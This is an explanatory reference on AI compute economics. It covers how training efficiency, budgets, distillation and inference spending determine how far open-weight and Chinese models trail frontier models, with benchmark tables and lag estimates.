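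Another difficulty is that reasoning models do well for their training compute partly because they use more compute with every answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B was eleven times cheaper to train than the older Qwen2.5-72B, but it produced about 60 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with about 8.5 million for the older model. At typical prices, its run cost roughly $38, about eleven times the older model's $3.40.

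Scher replies that the cost of use hardly matters for catastrophic risk, because a single task remains cheap in absolute terms. One study of AI-written software exploits put the cost at about $24 per successful exploit. The argument is persuasive for someone who needs one answer or one exploit, but less so for a company that wants to automate a great deal of work or an attacker who has to try thousands of targets.

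The statistical models also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The Epoch AI newsletter's author made this assumption in an earlier paper and now calls it clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical model may attribute to compute some of the gains that came from methods. And if a laboratory with excellent methods enters the dataset late, its arrival looks like progress over time, even if its methods have not changed for years.

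A simpler reason for suspicion is that a factor of 10 a year would imply that training became about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. The Epoch AI newsletter attributes much of the gain to better training data, and some of it to methods that help more as training runs grow. A count of FLOP leaves out the cost of good data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A newcomer whose compute bill falls tenfold may still have to pay most of the data bill, unless someone else has published a suitable dataset.

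Even so, several methods with different weaknesses all give a fall of several times a year. One estimate that depends less on statistics is toward the lower end of the range. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's other models to derive an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found for a modest score is consistent with this, since it comes to about fivefold a year when spread evenly over the two and a half years of their data.

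Scher also made a prediction that could settle part of the dispute. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher expected some model to reach 65 by 29 September 2026 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. That date has passed, but Artificial Analysis changed its index in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) collected scores from a newer version in June 2026, when the best closed model scored only 60. A score of 65 on the newer version is not equivalent to 65 on the old one, so checking the prediction would require running the old tests on new models.

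### When the weights are public

These estimates all apply to an actor who trains a model. For someone who downloads an open-weight model instead, the wait depends on how soon one with the capability is released and what hardware it requires.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper to a growing collection of benchmark results. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on the index. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

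Epoch AI's analysts calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and four months is the average. For each day, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score. If the open-weight model scored higher than an earlier leader in at least 5% of these trials, they treated it as having plausibly caught up.

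That test is generous. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has a score of 151.6. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, with a score of 153.5, five months earlier. By these scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind, but each score is uncertain by several points, so the two models may count as level under the generous test.

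Epoch AI also gives two reasons why four months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than an index of released models shows.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis from 2026, quantifies the first of these problems. It uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and sets a series of score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By this measure, open-weight models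 are now four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since.

The private figure may be somewhat too high, because people who run private tests often protect their questions by using outside companies to host Chinese models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Some of the "private" benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could inflate closed models' scores. But the authors speculate that the gap in real work is larger still, because big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers. For tasks that no public benchmark covers, eight to ten months seems a better planning estimate than three or four.

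Later measurements of the lag between open-weight and closed models vary. In mid-June 2026, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, nine points below the best closed model at the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work, has no new general figure after May 2026. It does give a lag of about seven months in September for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities.

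All these lags are measured in retrospect. *How far behind are open models* can time a gap only after an open-weight model has closed it, so the average leaves out any level that closed models reached long ago and open ones have never reached. The figures show the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight model can match. If the gap is growing, today's best closed model will stay ahead for longer than that.

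### From the data centre to the desktop

A model that is free to download may still be expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need about 500 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes. A company or university can rent enough hardware to run a model of that size, but most individuals have to wait for a smaller model that can do the same things.

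In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used GPQA and MMLU (tests of science and general knowledge), the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between answers. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open-weight models are especially likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

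The 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months is now more than a year old, and frontier models have improved a lot since then. One forecast suggests a longer wait for recent models. In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 in about 18 months, in late 2027. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026, so that level of capability would take about 21 months to reach a gaming card. This is one practitioner's opinion, and Osman calls the prediction conservative, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 estimate still holds.

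At g = 10, an individual with a thousandth of the necessary budget would wait three years to train such a model alone, much longer than either figure. If open-weight developers keep publishing, the same person may be able to run an equivalent model at home after one or two years, and sooner on rented machines. How fast training gets cheaper still matters, because it helps determine how soon a second-tier company can build the model that others download.

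### Average lags and particular tasks

A short average lag doesn't prove that open-weight models are nearly equal on a given dangerous task. An index combines many abilities into one number, and models with the same number can have different strengths. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual score on each benchmark with the score their scale predicted. On a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The average lag would therefore have been a poor guide to when a rival could match Claude at programming.

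Long tasks can also magnify a small difference between models. Suppose a procedure has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Two models that get each step right 99% and 97% of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first would complete about 60% of its attempts at the whole procedure and the second about 22%.

The average can also understate how good an open-weight model is at a particular task. People can train the model further on a narrow subject, which may improve it a good deal at one task while barely changing its general score. A model that is eight months behind overall could therefore match or surpass the frontier on the task that worries a government. The only way to find out is to test models on that task after someone has deliberately tried to improve them at it.

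## What preserves, widens or narrows a lead

In the simple model, a lead stays constant because every actor is assumed to have a fixed budget, use the same methods, rely only on its own models and always benefit from more performance. None of these assumptions holds for real developers. Some departures from them widen a lead, others narrow it, and a few leave its size unchanged but make it less useful.

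### Growing budgets

Suppose again that a leader trains with ten times its follower's compute and that efficiency improves tenfold a year for both, which puts the follower 12 months behind. Now suppose that only the leader triples its budget every year. The lags in the table are this reference's own calculations, using the formula ln R / ln g from the simple model.

| Years of tripling | Compute ratio | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level | Time since the leader was at the follower's present level |
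|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 30 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 90 | 23 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 270 | 29 months | 20 months |

The last two columns give the catch-up time and the calendar lag described earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. Here the leader's effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and the follower's only tenfold, so the leader covered the distance between them faster than the follower will. Analysts usually publish the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one requires a forecast. If the leader's budget is growing faster than the follower's, the published figure underestimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

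By spending more, the leader can reach a fixed level of capability sooner, but it cannot stop the follower from reaching that level. Suppose a capability requires 9,000 times the compute the follower has at the start. With constant budgets, the leader would reach it after 35 months and the follower after 47, giving the leader 12 months of exclusive use. If the leader tripled its budget every year, it would get there after 24 months and the follower still after 47, so the leader would have exclusive use for 23 months.

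If the follower's budget also triples each year, the ratio stays at ten and the lag falls to 8 months because both actors now progress thirtyfold a year.

Historically, the largest spenders have increased their budgets fastest. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, most of it by large compute investors, though they expect exponential growth to last only for a limited time. Spending may now be growing at more similar rates in the United States and China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. American spending is growing by roughly 76% a year and Chinese spending, by some estimates, by more than 80%. These figures come second-hand from a market-news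 site and cover much more than training. Epoch AI found that the gap between the two countries in training compute alone has grown, though not dramatically.

### Methods that favour large training runs

The simple model also assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models of two designs. The LSTM, a standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, used in nearly all current language models, lets each token draw directly on the earlier ones.

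The researchers compared how much compute the two designs needed to reach the same loss. As Epoch AI summarises the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage grew because the Transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute increases. For both designs, the loss follows a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. A Transformer with ten times the compute is therefore equivalent to an LSTM with about 24 times the compute.

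For example, a leader with ten times its follower's compute is ahead by a factor of 10 while both train LSTMs. If both switch to Transformers and keep the same budgets, the larger actor gains more, and its lead grows to a factor of about 24, measured in the compute an LSTM would need.

This widening happens once. If both actors go on training Transformers and nothing else changes, the leader's advantage in Transformer compute stays tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues find that, across a series of ever larger modern Transformers, efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a simpler Transformer. Some of the progress measured at the frontier may therefore have come from larger training runs, which grew about 4.2-fold a year, and not from new ideas. An individual on a constant budget would miss that part of the gain and wait longer for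 a given capability than the frontier rate suggests.

The size of the effect for today's models is much less certain. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is more than 20,000-fold. But the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curve has to hold over a further millionfold increase in compute. The researchers also tested how their central estimate of 3,360 for the total gain at 2023 levels of compute changed when they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they did not.

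Nobody has put as much effort into scaling LSTMs as into scaling Transformers, so better settings might also narrow the gap between them. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training procedure, was much worse for Transformers than the newer Adam, until others found settings that made the difference small.

The results for more recent methods favour the simple model. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later improvements to the Transformer and found that together they had raised efficiency by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7, depending on the measurement, with almost no change in the exponent. Such improvements help small and large training runs about equally, so they preserve the ratio between two actors. The experiments did not cover better data or post-training, which may account for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year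 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by methods that need larger runs.

### Secrecy and imitation

A leader can also be ahead because it has better methods than its rivals. The largest companies employ more researchers and no longer publish most of what they find. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect the companies' own teams to get these chips sooner and pay less for them than outside customers.

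Smaller laboratories have a reason to be inventive. Epoch AI examined whether a laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's compute could make up the difference through better methods. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A smaller company has to economise and may take risks on unusual designs that a company with much larger training runs would avoid. DeepSeek, for example, developed influential ways to use less memory and to train models to reason.

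Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and AI companies use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. Richer laboratories also pay researchers more. An early-career researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as one at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. These examples give little reason to expect poorer laboratories to innovate faster, though they do not prove that the inventions required great wealth.

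Imitating an advance is easier than making it first. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of protein structures, and within seven months a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its design produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half the compute and scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Other developers also imitated OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. The figure for R1 is fairly secure, but the one for o1 is a guess based on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards.

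If both figures are right, R1 does not fit the simple model. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should arrive 12 months later, but R1 reached several of o1-preview's benchmark levels after only 4.3 months. Closing a tenfold gap that quickly through general progress alone would require efficiency to rise about 600-fold a year. More plausibly, DeepSeek benefited from imitation or from unusually good methods of its own, or o1 took less compute than estimated. Large gains may also have been easy to find just after a new type of training was discovered, in which case the lag would usually be longer than R1's.

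Methods also spread from poor laboratories to rich ones, particularly when the poor laboratories publish. A discovery that both can copy leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would have to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

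### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower use the leader's model as well as its ideas. Advanced models need large amounts of high-quality training data, which another model can generate automatically, as Helen Toner explained to the US Senate's judiciary committee (Toner, 2026). CNAS, an American think tank, points out that developers also use distillation legitimately, such as to make smaller versions of their own models, and that they can target particular skills by choosing the prompts (CNAS, 2026).

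DeepSeek published a test of how much ability the transfer preserves. It trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on data from R1. The table shows the results as Epoch AI reports them. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests science. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
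| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model came within five points of R1 on MATH but trailed it by more than 22 points on GPQA. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude for the mathematics problems, but only severalfold for the science questions. Results from a single test can therefore greatly overstate what a follower gains overall from distillation.

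From broader evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not ten. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounted for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

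The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. On past trends, this should give them a 13-month lead, but the institute estimates that distillation cuts it by about 6.5 months. Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving the lead is equivalent to reducing the ratio to its square root, from 16 to 4. Distillation would then help Chinese laboratories as much as a fourfold increase in compute. This agrees with the several-fold gain above but only weakly confirms it, because both estimates rely partly on the R1 experiments.

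Distillation helps a follower approach a leader more than overtake one, because the follower trains on answers the leader's model can already give. The follower also has to wait until the leader offers the model to customers, and by then the leader may be training the next one. ChinaTalk compares the follower to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another, sheltered from the wind, but loses that shelter when drawing level.

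To go further, a laboratory has to use reinforcement learning, in which its model learns from its own attempts at problems. Distillation can make this easier by providing a good starting point and leaving more compute for the later stages. In mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, reinforcement learning might let a follower surpass the model it copied. That last part of its progress would come from its own training, for which compute again matters.

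Experts disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By one rough estimate, MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, whereas DeepSeek's experiment with R1 needed about 4 billion. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the reported campaigns as very mixed and notes that much distillation consists of cleaning up existing data, a task many models can handle. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models give reasoning a good start but denies that such data are the main driver of Chinese progress.

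ChinaTalk, by contrast, suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months, counting every benefit of arriving later. Specialist companies sell new datasets and practice tasks to frontier laboratories at a high price, then often sell them more widely and much more cheaply months later. Two equally able laboratories could therefore get the same result at very different costs just because one waited.

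The dispute may soon become easier to settle, because American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who collect large numbers of answers. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers obtain 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences last and distillation really has halved what would otherwise be a 13-month gap, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind, whereas Beren's view implies that they should not.

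The defences do not hide the code Claude writes for a customer or the actions it takes, such as editing a file or running a test, and the customer can train another model on both. Distillers have concentrated on programming. MiniMax alone accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, mainly on programming tasks that take a model many steps. A follower could therefore come close to the leader in programming even if its average lag grows.

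### Ceilings and contests

A leader's extra performance has value only while somebody can use it. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would now make little practical difference. Pilz and colleagues also give the example of a voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed list of commands. A better understanding of rare words does not improve such a device.

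When the leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the ceiling 12 months later. The leader would still have ten times as much compute but could no longer get a better product from it. Diminishing returns similarly shrink the leader's advantage, but gradually.

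AI as a whole is not necessarily close to a ceiling. A model might in theory learn everything about a task that can be learned from its training data, but the researchers who proposed this limit found it only in a simplified experiment. Ceilings on usefulness are more common and apply to individual products. A company that only needs a filter for abusive comments may soon have no reason to buy the best model, but one that wants to automate research might pay for every improvement.

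An early leader can also keep its customers and remain dominant in the market after it loses its technical advantage. Google, for instance, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, and people who rely on such products may not switch to an equally good rival. Early profits may also let a company grow large enough to offer lower prices.

A fixed ceiling matters less in zero-sum contests such as trading and litigation, where only being ahead of the rival counts. Even a small edge can be valuable if the contest is repeated. If the better of two models wins each independent contest 56% of the time, it would win most of a series of 101 contests nearly nine times in ten. A trader who makes thousands of transactions a day benefits from such an edge far more than a company that argues one case in court.

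### The American lead over China

The competition between American and Chinese developers is the best available test of whether leads persist. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap varied between four and 14 months. (Epoch AI's average of four months for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, covers only the period since January 2026 and uses a more generous test of when a model has caught up.)

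The same data show both the access effect and the lasting lead. Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fifth of what GPT-4 took. It scored 145 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, the top-scoring model of early 2023. But OpenAI's GPT-5, the top-scoring model of Kimi's time, had scored 150 three months earlier. GPT-5 took perhaps 16 times as much compute as Kimi, though that estimate is speculative.

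A lag measured in months rises and falls with when companies release models. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all scored about 145, while the best American score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August to 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. A Chinese release with a higher score would have cut the lag at once, even if progress in the laboratories had been steady. The extremes of four and 14 months are therefore weaker evidence of the underlying trend than the average is.

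Reports that China has almost caught up usually compare scores instead of dates. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its lower figure could still be right. A small difference in scores can correspond to many months of work, and scores on a test with a maximum tend to converge as models approach that maximum.

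Some percentage leads have little meaning. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in the vote-based Arena ranking, with a score of 1,503 to 1,464. Only the difference between scores matters on this type of scale, and a 39-point difference means that the American model should win about 56% of the votes between the two. Adding 1,000 to every score would reduce the lead to 1.6% without changing that prediction.

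The latest estimates of the lead, measured in months, do not suggest that it is disappearing. In December 2026, ChinaTalk put the gap at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could widen to nine months. He quotes scores of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That 28% shortfall is hard to reconcile with a gap of 3% the month before unless the tests differ greatly in difficulty. Ahmed names export controls, the state of China's chip industry and the measures against distillation as causes. Because all three operate at once, a wider gap would not show how much distillation had mattered.

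The true lead may be somewhat longer than these figures. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article adds two months for this reason, which is its writer's personal estimate. Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind over the past year, even as commentators have continued to describe China as catching up.

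The record supports the prediction that leads persist, but it does not confirm why they do. If the compute ratio stayed roughly constant, as Epoch AI tentatively believes, the simple model predicts a stable lag. If the ratio grew, copying or better Chinese methods must have offset the increase. The lead also belongs to the United States more than to any one company, since first place on the index passed from OpenAI to Google in 2025.

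Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by preventing distillation and evasion of export controls. The company would benefit from such policies, but the lower figure is plausible, since the Institute for Progress expects a 16-fold compute advantage to give a lead of 13 months without distillation. At the same rate of progress, a 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold in effective compute, roughly ten times the present ratio.

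## Computing capacity for running models

The leads described so far come mostly from unequal training. Two actors with the same model can still have unequal power, because every run of the model takes compute and one actor may have more of it.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is an unusually clear example of how using more computation to run a model can improve its performance. Its neural network can pick a move directly, or a search program can consult the network thousands of times before each move. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) gives the program's estimated ratings as 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. By the usual rating formula, the version without search should win about one game in 200,000 against the other, although both use the same network.

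### Copies, speed and time per problem

A budget for inference can pay for more copies of a model, faster copies or longer work on each problem. The number of copies and the work each one does compete for the same chips:

total inference compute = number of copies × compute per copy

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million AI workers, roughly 1% of the human working population. If each needed a hundred times as much compute, the same chips would support only 70,000. A year later, two writers for Epoch AI argued that data centre construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

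Ord applies the same arithmetic to the day a developer finishes a new model. The developer can immediately use the chips that trained the model to run copies of it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects there to be millions of copies. But if the model gets its ability from a hundredfold increase in inference, the developer can use it for only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that gets its ability from training.

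Running more copies of a model helps little when each step of a job depends on the one before. Faster hardware speeds up such jobs, but longer reasoning delays them. Ord notes that a hundredfold increase in inference may make a model slower instead of reducing the number of copies that can run. That slowness would be a serious drawback in trading or in defending a network under attack.

### Equal weights and a hundredfold difference in budget

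Suppose a small actor can spend $1,000 a month on inference and a large one $100,000. Both have the same model and want it to do a job that takes $10,000 of computation. The large actor can do the job ten times a month, and the small actor can't do it at all.

If the price of this work falls tenfold for everyone, the job costs $1,000, so the small actor can do it once a month and the large one a hundred times. The ratio between their budgets is still one hundred. The small actor has crossed a threshold, which is the access effect again. The large actor's monthly budget now pays for work that used to cost $1 million, so it can attempt harder problems, which is the performance effect.

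Repeated attempts at a single problem work out differently. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1%, and the small actor can afford one attempt and the large actor a hundred. Their chances of solving the problem are 1% and 63%. If the price of an attempt falls tenfold, their chances rise to about 10% and over 99.99%. After another tenfold fall, the small actor's chance is 63%, while the large actor has almost nothing left to gain on this problem. As the price keeps falling, the small actor eventually catches up on any one solvable problem, even though the ratio of their budgets never changes.

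This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the model has some chance of success, and that somebody can recognise a correct answer. At least one of these assumptions is often false for real tasks.

### What longer and repeated runs achieve

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) measures how larger token budgets affect models' success on cyber tasks. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the tests with the security firm Irregular and let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than testers usually allow. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For around 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

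AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic line through those two points, each doubling of the budget adds about 5 percentage points, so an actor with a hundred times another's budget has a success rate about 36 points higher. When tokens get cheaper, both actors' success rates rise, and the gap stays at about 36 points until the richer actor approaches the ceiling.

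However, the gap seems to be growing with successive models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) applies METR's time horizon to cyber tasks, with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Someone who can pay for long runs has therefore seen faster progress than someone who can't, even though both could use each new model.

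How much a larger budget helps depends heavily on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than testers normally use. The table shows the average gain.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
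| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The programming figure is small partly because testers already use generous budgets for programming tests. On HealthBench, though, more than 600 times the usual budget brought almost no improvement. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or testing an exploit.

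Another part of the experiment supports this. Repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. A rich actor gets less from its spending if it can't tell good answers from bad ones.

Mathematical proofs are easy to check if the model writes them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

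Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to its setup. Across all attempts, it solved five of the problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to $44,000.

The successful runs were cheap. On the three additional problems they cost between $363 and $1,384, all above the original limit of $300. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including all 172 on the other problems. A hobbyist who happened to choose the right problem might have solved it for a few hundred dollars, while an actor with $220,000 could try the whole list.

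Epoch AI does not present the extra attempts as a systematic test of larger budgets, and the 172 failures suggest that this model could not solve many of the problems at any budget Epoch AI was willing to spend. AI could solve some of them, however. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

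### How fast running costs fall

The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task. *Token Arena* (2026) defines the cost of a correct answer as

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens used ÷ accuracy

Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 10,000 tokens per question and is right half the time. A correct answer costs 20 cents. A second model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 100,000 per question and is right 80% of the time. Its correct answers cost 25 cents each, although its tokens cost a fifth as much. The number of tokens can differ by far more than a factor of ten between kinds of work. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a programming task that a model carries out by itself takes about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

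Researchers get very different rates of price decline depending on which price they follow. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* highlights a study that follows the price of the cheapest tokens from any model that reaches a given score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies prices by the number of tokens used to get the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 listed prices to build a price index for the whole market, adjusted for model capability. The last column of the table is calculated from the yearly rates.

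| What the measure follows | Source | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed token price of the same model | Zhu | 7% | 33 years |
| Token prices across the market, adjusted for capability | Zhu | 40% | 4.5 years |
| Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Cost of completing a task | Epoch AI | 13-fold | 11 months |
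| Cheapest tokens at a given score | Epoch AI | 9- to 900-fold | 4 to 13 months |

The first row matters for anyone who must keep using the same weights. A model's listed price hardly changes after its release, so nearly all of the saving comes from switching to a newer model that does the same work for less. In the example of the two budgets, the small actor would normally have to switch models to benefit from a tenfold fall in price.

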